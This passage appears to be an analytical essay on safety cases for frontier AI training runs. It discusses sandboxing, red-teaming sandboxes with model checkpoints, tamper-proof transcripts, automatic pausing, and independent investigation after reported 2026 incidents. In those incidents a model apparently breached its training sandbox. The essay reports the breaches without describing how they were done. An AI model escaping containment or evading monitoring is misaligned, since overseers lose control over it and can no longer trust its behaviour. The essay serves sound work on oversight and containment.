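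*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training, and to deploy. After the breaches, OpenAI moved in this direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

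The guidelines summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* recommend attacking the sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run, storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. Each measure addresses a weakness that contributed to the July breach or made it harder to investigate. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model, inside or outside the company.

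A safety case for a training run also has to cover the versions of the model that later updates will produce. Having the current version attack the sandbox isn't enough, because a later version may find a gap that this one missed. A limit on output that holds whatever policy the model learns is one of the few kinds of evidence that can cover the whole run, although it usually supports only a narrow claim.

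OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, but it concludes from the July breach that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. That seems right for configured sandboxes, and it is also sensible for proved ones, because a second, independent barrier still protects if an assumption of the proof is false.

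After a breach, people have to work out which claim in the safety case was wrong. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants independent investigators to ask, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned countermeasures would address the root causes. The answer to the last question can differ for the model and the boundary, because further training might remove the behaviour from one model but leave the gap in the boundary open for the next.

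OpenAI's safety decisions may go to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside auditors would also help, since METR found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot exercise three months after the Hugging Face breach.
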